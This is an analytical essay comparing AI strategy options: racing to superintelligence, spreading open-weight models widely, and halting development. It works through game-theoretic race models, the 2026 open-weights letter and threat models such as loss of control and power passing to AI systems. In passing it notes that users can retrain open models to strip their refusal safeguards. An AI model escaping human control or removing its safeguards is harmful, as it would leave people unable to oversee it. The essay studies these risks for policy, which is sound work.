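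A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, a weak team usually can't catch up that way.

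Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, all the teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. Against that, it now runs an extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

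*s* = µ / (*en*)

or at complete safety if that number is more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks. They seldom win, so a dangerous design seldom harms them.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader sets its level of precautions at *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than that, the runner-up would have a reason to cut corners and overtake it.

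If two teams have full enmity (*e* = 1) and µ = 2, then with no information *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both teams are completely safe. With private information, *s* = *c*/2, so a winner with a capability of 1.2 has a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk is one in three. With public information, if the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1, the leader sets its safety at 0.4. This gives it a score of 1.1, the same as the runner-up could reach with no precautions. The leader then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over all possible gaps in capability, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

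The formulas give these chances of disaster for that case and a few variations on it:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity halved (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Capability matters more (µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when the technology rewards skill more than recklessness (a higher µ). Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's position, including its own. If teams do have information, the race is safer when each knows only its own position than when all positions are public, except when enmity and µ are both low.

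The model partly supports Aschenbrenner. In it, a leader with a large enough advantage takes full precautions even at maximum enmity, which is what he hopes a two-year lead would allow. But his argument holds only if racing widens the gap. If both sides speed up and the gap stays the same, neither is any safer.

It can also give a rough estimate of how much misjudging the regime raises the risk of disaster. In a slow world where defence holds, a country can survive losing the race, so the true value of *e* might be only 0.2. Two teams that understood this, with µ = 2 and public information, would run about a 10% risk of disaster. If they wrongly believed that losing meant subjugation, they would act as though *e* were 1, and the risk would be 42%.

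These percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, teams choose their safety level once, and nobody can learn from a near miss or repair a fault. That fits a takeoff lasting weeks better than one lasting years, so the model probably overstates the danger when takeoff is slow.

### Whether the premises defeat the race

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from the same assumptions that are used to justify it. They grant that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. From these premises they derive three dangers that a racing state would have to overcome one after another.

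A rival that understands the importance of superintelligence has reason to attack the project before it is finished. The racing state avoids this danger only if the rival hasn't noticed that importance, doesn't know how far the project has got, or expects to win. If the rival hasn't noticed, there is nobody to race. The rival is unlikely to be unaware of the project's progress, because data centres of this size are hard to hide. And if the rival expects to win, the contest must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

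If the project survives, its makers have to control the system they build. To give them a decisive advantage, the system must be able to defeat every military and every other AI, and it could hardly get that far ahead unless capabilities were rising extremely fast. That pace would leave researchers very little time to develop methods of control, and losing control of such a powerful system could do more damage than losing control of a weaker one.

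The few people who control a superintelligence could use it to overpower opponents at home as easily as abroad. A country that raced to protect democracy might lose it to the people running its own AI project, particularly since a race requires speed and secrecy, which leave little room for public oversight.

The word "self-defeating" in the paper's subtitle seems too strong for what the paper establishes. It shows that the prize and the danger grow together, which is an important point against anyone who counts only the prize. But it doesn't show that the danger is always greater, and in its own example the American government still builds.

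They also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10*q* for restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing, so restraint is better whenever *q* is above 1/9. With these payoffs, a government could do better by holding back even if it thought its rival would probably race.

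Someone who favors racing would object to valuing a lone win at only 2. If winning alone meant permanent security and a world of free countries, it might be worth 12, and then racing would be better whatever the rival did. The two sides disagree more about how good winning would be than about the logic.

### Four versions of the same choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace this disagreement by revising one set of payoffs three times. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter. Each row gives the payoff to one country:

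| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As racers see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the extra risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the gains from cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the second row, the payoff when both race is lower because several kinds of catastrophe become more likely, including war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual shift of power to AI systems. Some of these could happen even if researchers solved alignment.

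Another reason for the lower number is that racing leaves less time for safety research. Suppose that racing doubles the speed of development, so that each generation of AI lasts six months instead of twelve. Safety researchers then have half as long to study each generation and use it as an assistant. Safety research does need frontier systems, as racers argue, but it also needs time with them. Aschenbrenner could reply that a country should race early so that it can pause late, when the systems are most worth studying. That works if the country still has its lead by then.

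In the third row, winning alone is no better than mutual restraint. Racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. Only in the last row is restraint the best response to a rival that holds back, so the case for restraint depends heavily on that 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the number by citing the benefits of shared safety research, inspection and enforceable rules, but they don't estimate how likely governments are to agree on any of these. They also decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. That is one of the conditions that make racing a suitable strategy, so they leave part of the case for racing unanswered.

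Aschenbrenner expects agreements not to build superintelligence to collapse. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have overturned the balance by cheating and building some more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on owning any nuclear weapons at all. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a country that cheats for a few months wins everything, and everyone knows it.

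Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which other states could see, and that inspection needn't be perfect when both sides gain so much from restraint. Neither they nor the racers can point to a real case. But the racers' reply is much weaker outside the fast takeoff they assume. If takeoff lasts for years, a country gains very little from a few months of cheating, and other countries have time to notice and respond.

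Aschenbrenner's record gives some support to the case for racing. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. But much of the plan depends on politics. Governments have loosened export controls where he expected them to tighten security, and a lead that others can steal or buy won't give the leader time for a six-month pause.

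### Racing an absent rival

The Manhattan Project, the model for the Commission's proposal, began as a race against Germany. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the physicists who fled to Britain and the United States knew how good their former colleagues were. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The German army started a uranium project that autumn. But early in 1942 it concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the work, which continued on a small scale, mainly towards a reactor. That year the Americans turned their research into a vast industrial programme.

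The Manhattan Project's scientists thought they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb, and didn't know that Germany had dropped out. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because he thought it no longer had a purpose, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the Americans dropped two bombs on Japan in August. Spies had meanwhile passed the design to the Soviet Union, which copied it for its own first bomb, so the race against Germany ended up helping the Soviet Union catch up.

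The decision of 1942 is hard to call a mistake, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it justified an enormous effort. Not everyone thought it justified every risk, though. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leading physicists, discussed the fear that a test might set fire to the atmosphere, and said that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending humanity. The decision to carry on after Strasbourg is more open to criticism. Its defenders can argue that the bomb shortened the war with Japan and that the United States was better off having it before Stalin did, but those were not the reasons the scientists had joined the project.

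China is a far stronger competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons, and its laboratories are only months behind. But it is doubtful whether its government is racing for superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for that view in public rhetoric or the available evidence on investment. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's position even with Xi Jinping's. Xi could easily sound cautious while racing, though, and a secret programme would leave few public traces, so an American government can't rule one out. It can keep looking for evidence and decide in advance what finding would persuade it to slow down.

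## Distributing powerful AI widely

A successful race would leave one country, or a few people in it, more powerful than everyone else combined. Some strategists think this would be dangerous whoever won, so they want to spread powerful AI widely enough that nobody can get that far ahead. Elon Musk gave this reason for helping to found OpenAI in 2015. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quotes him as saying that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it.

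A company that distributes a model by selling access to it can still cut customers off. Publishing the weights is a much firmer commitment, because the company can't recall them. Most of the argument is therefore about open weights.

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the performance of the best American models. Reports followed that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories.

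The signatories argue that US leadership in AI will depend on getting it into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, not on any single frontier model. This is close to Ding's argument about earlier technologies. A start-up or university can adapt an open model without paying to train one, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, the signatories point out that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Closed models can also leak, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and a country that relies on a few of them is vulnerable if any one fails. The signatories admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but think a ban is the wrong response.

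Many of these companies sell chips, computing services or software that runs on other companies' models, so cheap models are good for their business. Fortune (2026) asked whether their support was genuine. But Google and OpenAI also signed, although both depend on selling access to closed models. Anthropic, which has the same business, was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

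Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but thought wide access at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, he worried that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas preparing a defence would take years. The two sides therefore agree on most of the economics but disagree about the offense-defense balance.

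### Building the defences as well

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) supports a version of this strategy that doesn't assume a favorable balance. He calls it "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that people should speed up protective technologies more than those that help attackers, and "decentralized" means that the protection shouldn't depend on a central authority.

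He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Laboratories sequence the virus, and within a day a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it. Most people do little, but 60% put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Buildings already filter their air, so this is enough to stop the spread, and the pandemic ends within two months.

Buterin thinks that decentralisation and defence need each other. Free societies do well when defence is easy, but when it is hard he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. He criticises people who want to decentralise AI but pay little attention to defence. If attackers have the advantage, decentralising AI this way leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. It also gives somebody the chance to offer protection and then stay in charge permanently, so distribution could lead to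 the dictatorship it was supposed to prevent.

The objection he found most compelling is that protective technologies may arrive too late. Better air filters and safer software might take fifty years, but superintelligence could be six years away. If making developers, users and others legally liable for harm proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week, and they could authorise either all the machines or none. Although he is a prominent advocate of decentralisation, he would accept this central control if takeoff looked dangerous.

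### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally against restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology.

They also doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. If a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email to an accountant, the text could be used for marketing or for fraud, and the model has no information about which use is intended. The effective defences therefore apply after the email is written, and include email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Similarly, a government can make bioweapons harder to build by controlling dangerous materials and equipment, whether or not the builder has used AI.

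Narayanan and Kapoor call the alternative nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. They think it would concentrate the market and make society brittle. If thousands of products rely on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Windows let worms spread through the world's computers in the 2000s. A country that relies on keeping AI scarce is also badly prepared if somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one.

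Narayanan and Kapoor think some policies, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help in any future. They put open releases in a second group, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course. That readiness is less useful for open releases than for most policies, because a government can stop further releases but can't retrieve the models already out.

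Distributing powerful AI widely suits a world where AI improves over years, defenders adopt it quickly, and an attacker needs much more than a model. When progress is gradual, a bad release tends to cause small harms before large ones, so people have time to react. If an attack also requires a laboratory, rare materials and practical skill, the authorities have several chances to stop it.

Slow adoption makes quick defence difficult, though. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the same institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital may take three years to approve a new security system, while a criminal can download a model immediately. They argue that governments should spend heavily on helping defenders, but admit that the American government has a poor record of doing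 so.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines how distribution could fail. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Keeping this secret would only have delayed disaster, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Bostrom hypothesises that some future technology will be like this, and will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with each other. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

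An open-weight model could create such a situation if it enabled a small group to cause mass deaths. Within days of its release, copies would be running in many countries. Nearly everyone would use them harmlessly, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction even if sure of being caught. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter them, so defenders would have to stop them or protect every target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that some infrastructure runs on software whose maker has gone out of business, and that an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders have overlooked.

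The harm a single successful attack can do depends on the weapon. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If they built a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they built a disease that could kill billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years. After the first attack, the developer might regret publishing the model but could do nothing about the copies.

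Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the would-be attackers to give up might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or several thousand, and halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the hypothesis. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, and he warned against basing policy on very unlikely extremes. The lack of a trend is some evidence against the hypothesis, but easily made nuclear weapons would have arrived without one.

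### What happens as the number of actors grows

Suppose that *n* actors have a dangerous capability and that each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, ten actors produce a yearly risk of about 1%. A hundred actors raise it to about 10%, and a thousand to 63%. With ten thousand, a catastrophe is almost certain.

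Now let *d* be the probability that defenders stop any given attempt. The risk becomes

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*

Defenders would have to stop 99% of attempts to cause harm for a thousand actors to be no more dangerous than ten whom nobody is trying to stop. There are a hundred times as many actors, so only one attempt in a hundred can be allowed to succeed.

Defenders get the model too, though, so publication may raise *d* as well as *n*. As long as *p* is small, publication reduces the risk if it shrinks the share of attempts that get through by a larger factor than it multiplies the actors. The two pairs of cases below use invented numbers, with *p* still at 0.1%:

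| | Capable actors | Attempts stopped | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, model withheld | 500 | 50% | 22% |
| Software, model published | 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| Biology, model withheld | 10 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Biology, model published | 1,000 | 60% | 33% |

In the software example, many attackers already have similar tools, so publication only doubles their number, while the share of attempts that succeed falls from 50% to 10%. In the biology example, publication multiplies the number of attackers by a hundred and hardly improves the defences.

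The assumption of independence is wrong, partly because attackers share methods and face the same obstacles. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some unknown obstacle stops every attacker, and that otherwise each actor's probability of causing a catastrophe is 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but with a thousand actors and no defence, the risk of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 43%, and it can't exceed 50% however many actors there are. If the obstacle doesn't exist, however, two or more catastrophes in the same year are quite likely. Attempts also influence one another, since a successful attack may inspire imitators and a failed one may lead governments to tighten controls. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how risk grows with access than for predicting the level of risk.

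### A closer race

Wide distribution can also go wrong without terrorists if takeoff is fast. Bostrom's 2017 paper mostly concerns developers who publish their algorithms and source code. When everyone has these, only computing power and data separate the front-runner from the rest, so more developers end up close to the frontier. A developer with many close rivals would fall behind if it took the six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead for, since at least one rival would probably go ahead without pausing. It would also fall behind if it used a safeguard that made its AI run a hundred times slower. In a slow takeoff, it could catch up more easily.

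Openness may not spread power evenly. If everyone has the same software, those with the most computers, mainly large companies and governments, can run the most copies. Bostrom does agree that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise advanced AI. Some people hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, but systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw.

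### When publication helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest judging each case by whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good defence exists, and how easily that defence can reach everyone who needs it. Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Published model weights, for example, help those who can't afford to train a model themselves.

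Software flaws do well on these tests because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

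Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison between AI and computer security was often weaker than AI researchers assumed, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used AI to fake a chief executive's voice, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, so their conclusion alone isn't a reason to keep the research secret. They were also writing when text generators were the main worry. The comparison fits much better for an AI agent that finds flaws in software.

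Much recent work on open weights concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and earlier open models. This is the right comparison for a single decision, but it can mislead over many. If every developer compares its new model with the last one published, each release may seem to add little risk, while the total can grow to a level nobody would have approved at the start. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That advice is harder to follow when foreign rivals will publish anyway, because an American company that holds back may deny attackers a capability for only a few months.

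Safeguards inside an open model provide limited protection, because users can retrain the model to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse harmful requests is a brittle defence in closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can at least watch for misuse, ban the users responsible and repair the model. *Beyond the Binary*, a paper from February 2026, recommends openness where people can manage the risks, together with investment in the ability to monitor and respond to misuse. It treats both as necessary, since well-meant openness could otherwise make people less safe.

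### Withholding a defender's tool

Restricting access does harm in the opposite case, where AI helps defenders more than attackers. In the software example above, withholding the model leaves the yearly risk at 22% when it could be 10%.

Fuzzers are programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to find its flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers have been better than people at this for years and that anyone can download them. They became an important tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. If governments had restricted fuzzers, determined attackers could still have written their own. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption with export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. It later backed down, and online banking now depends on encryption. These cases favor openness, although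 teenagers were able to bring down major websites before defenses improved.

Whoever restricts a technology must decide who may use it, and that authority can be wrong. Buterin cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air. Restrictions also tend to grow. A government that wants to keep a capability scarce might begin by restricting open weights, then limit access to paid models, and finally control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

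Bostrom thinks that to survive easy nukes, governments would need to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an attack. He describes a tag that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. At about $140 a person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. It might save civilisation if nukes were easy to make, but if defenders were winning anyway, it would give a government extraordinary power over its citizens for very little benefit.

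### Defenders first

Staged access is a compromise in which defenders get a new capability before everyone else. Computer-security researchers have long done this by telling a software maker about a flaw and giving it time to fix it, often about a month, before telling the public. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019 for GPT-2, a text-generating model, and released progressively larger versions over several months. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile.

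A head start is useful only if defenders can finish their work before attackers get comparable AI. If open models are a few months behind the frontier, a browser maker has time to find and repair many of its browser's flaws, but a waterworks that updates its software every few years does not. Vaccines also take too long, if Amodei is right, so defenders against biological attacks would gain more by spending those months on quicker measures, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

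Developers also have to choose which defenders get access. Limiting it to large technology companies leaves out schools, small hospitals and local governments, which are among the easiest targets. But if developers include everyone who needs protection, somebody will probably leak or misuse the model. Kapoor and Narayanan describe Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access, as important but insufficient. Many of the weakest organisations would need money and staff as well as a model.

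Someone also has to find out what a model can do before its developer releases it. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He admits China would have to take part, because a lab outside the system could publish a dangerous model while everyone else was still testing. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions, think voluntary testing before release could give defenders valuable time if governments did it well. The two sides disagree less about testing than about open weights in general.

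Developers could then use the tests to decide whether to publish a model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose spreading a technology widely when it favors defence, and restricting it when it favors attack and could cause a catastrophe. But one model may be good at both repairing software and designing biological viruses. Publishing it would give software defenders a useful tool, but would also give everyone the biological knowledge. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have been studying modular ways of training models, which Amodei considers promising for making open weights safer. If these methods work well enough, a developer might be able to publish a model that has the software skills but not the knowledge of virology.

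## Halting development

Supporters of a halt expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable if developers build it with anything like today's methods. It would then hardly matter whether one country owned it or everyone could download it, so they want development to stop until researchers know how to make it safe.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put their number at over 50,000. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first to sign, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and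 Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

The Statement could eventually allow superintelligence, while a bill in the US Congress would ban it permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Both go further than the 2026 pacing proposals, which would slow development without stopping it.

### An off switch first

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, argue for a halt by comparing four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In a US National Project, the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI development everywhere. Under Light-Touch, governments mostly leave the companies alone, as they do now. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI weak by threatening to attack one another's projects.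 Barnett and Scher favor Off Switch and Halt, in which governments cooperate to build the means to stop AI development and later use them.

They rate the level of each major risk in these scenarios. "Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a global dictatorship.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
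| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are judgments, and the top row describes a halt that governments have achieved. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one as a separate drawback. They also admit that a halt delays AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy, since somebody still has to work out how to build safe systems, which could take decades.

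Advocates of halting development reject the national project even if the United States would win the race. They argue that if nobody knows how to control the system, power will end up with the AI rather than the country that built it.

The "off switch" consists of the laws, institutions and technical tools that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work and check that it had stopped. They could build it without first agreeing that a halt is necessary. MIRI's *Summary* of the report describes a short pause, perhaps after an AI disaster, that gives governments time to arrange a long moratorium. Governments would monitor advanced chips, restrict publication of algorithms that make superintelligence cheaper to build, and steer key researchers towards safer work. Narrow AI systems for medicine could continue. Chips are currently the easiest to control because their supply chain is fragile,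 but MIRI warns that controlling them will become much less promising if the supply chain expands first.

### What a halt needs

A halt suits a world where methods for controlling AI lag far behind its capabilities, no developer could use a lead to close that gap, and governments can tell whether everyone has stopped. Verification depends on what hardware AI development requires. Inspectors can find a data centre with many thousands of advanced chips, but they would have little hope of detecting the same work if a better algorithm let people do it on ordinary computers.

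With a long lead and a slow takeoff, a careful developer could make each generation of AI safe and still stay ahead. Halting gives up this opportunity and can also leave the world more dangerous than before.

### When only some developers stop

In a partial halt, the most cautious developers tend to lose their lead, a risk described in the three-strategy analysis. If the leader stops and a rival six months behind continues, the rival will be six months ahead after a year. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* adds that a unilateral halt isn't credible unless others can verify it, so it may not persuade anyone else to stop.

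A halt that exempts national security work could have a similar effect within one country. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worries that it would push AI development into the military, where there would be less openness, more emphasis on destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety research.

Whether a state should expect its rival to keep going is the subject of a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, and each either races or halts. The outcome depends on four quantities:

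- Δ is the front-runner's lead in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of an AI that nobody controls. Both states pay it, whoever built the system, and it can be greater than 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.

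An AI built by a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. One built by a state that halted has none. If both states make the same choice,

front-runner's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Racing while the other halts is worth an extra 0.15 of capability.

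Take Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and *W* = 1. The front-runner has an 88% chance of winning if both race or both halt. If only the laggard races, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the front-runner's chance falls to 62%. With *C* = 2, the formulas give these payoffs, the front-runner's first:

| | Laggard halts | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner halts | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Front-runner races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

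The front-runner does better by halting and the laggard does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion, because the laggard takes advantage of the front-runner's caution.

With the same lead, both states race if *C* is below about 1.4 (the Preemption world) and both halt if *C* is above about 3.6 (Safe Harmony). The remaining world, Trust, is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. It appears when the lead is smaller, for example when Δ is 0.1 and *C* is 3.

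Halting alone in Subversion can make sense for the front-runner. Compared with a race between both states, it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to under 6% but raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It becomes a mistake if the front-runner has overestimated *C*. If the true value is 0.5, halting alone gives the front-runner 0.59, compared with 0.67 from racing.

A careless laggard seems to do surprisingly little damage when the front-runner halts. If the chances of winning are held fixed, the halt increases the total risk of catastrophe only if the laggard's AI would fail more than half the time. But this result depends on the model's peculiar assumption that a state that halts can still win, and that its AI is then perfectly safe. "Halting" therefore means pausing to do safety work. A front-runner that stopped for good would eventually lose, and the world would face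 whatever risk the laggard's AI posed.

A smaller winner's advantage makes agreement easier. If *W* drops from 1 to 0.7 in the example, the laggard is willing to join the halt once *C* exceeds 2.2. Doubling σ has a larger effect, lowering the threshold to 1.6. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see *C* as high, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't show that a government in second place would give up its chance of coming first. The model also gives both states the same *C*. If the laggard fears catastrophe less than the front-runner does, Subversion becomes more likely.

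The laggard could also stop first. If it is going to lose anyway, it may prefer to lose to a rival that has time to be careful. In the same example with *C* = 1, both states race if they choose simultaneously, and the laggard's payoff is −0.05. If the laggard halts first and can prove that it has, the front-runner prefers to halt too, and the laggard's payoff rises to 0.12. The laggard could then raise its payoff to 0.26 by secretly starting again, so the front-runner has to be able to inspect the laggard's activities.

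Even with inspection, halting development makes sense only for a laggard that would rather live under the front-runner's dominance than risk an AI that nobody controls, and that would gain little from finishing second. In a slow takeoff where defence remains effective, a superintelligence weaker than the front-runner's might still protect a country very well, and a government that gave up building one would have made itself vulnerable for nothing.

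### What piles up during a halt

A halt that everyone obeys may still make the later transition more dangerous, because chips can keep improving during the halt. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* calls this stored-up potential a hardware overhang. Unused algorithms can also create an overhang.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated how large an overhang could be. If three generations of chips came out during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing by the end. The post argues that a sharp jump is unlikely because a pause would hold back several things at once, including chip production and the arrival of new researchers. AI Impacts looked for overhangs in other technologies and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, although few technologies have gone through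 anything like a worldwide ban followed by a sudden release.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple views of what happens when a developer resumes work after a pause. The developer might catch up to where it would have been otherwise, or continue at its old speed from where it stopped. The truth is probably in between, partly because developers learn by doing. A huge training run goes better if the developer has already completed one a tenth of the size.

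The danger of a partial halt depends on whether a leading developer that pauses can quickly catch up afterward. If it can, its capabilities may jump alarmingly, but it hasn't permanently lost its position. If it can't, the jump is small, but the developer loses its lead permanently. Critics of a halt therefore can't argue that it would cause both a large jump and a permanent loss of the lead for the same developer.

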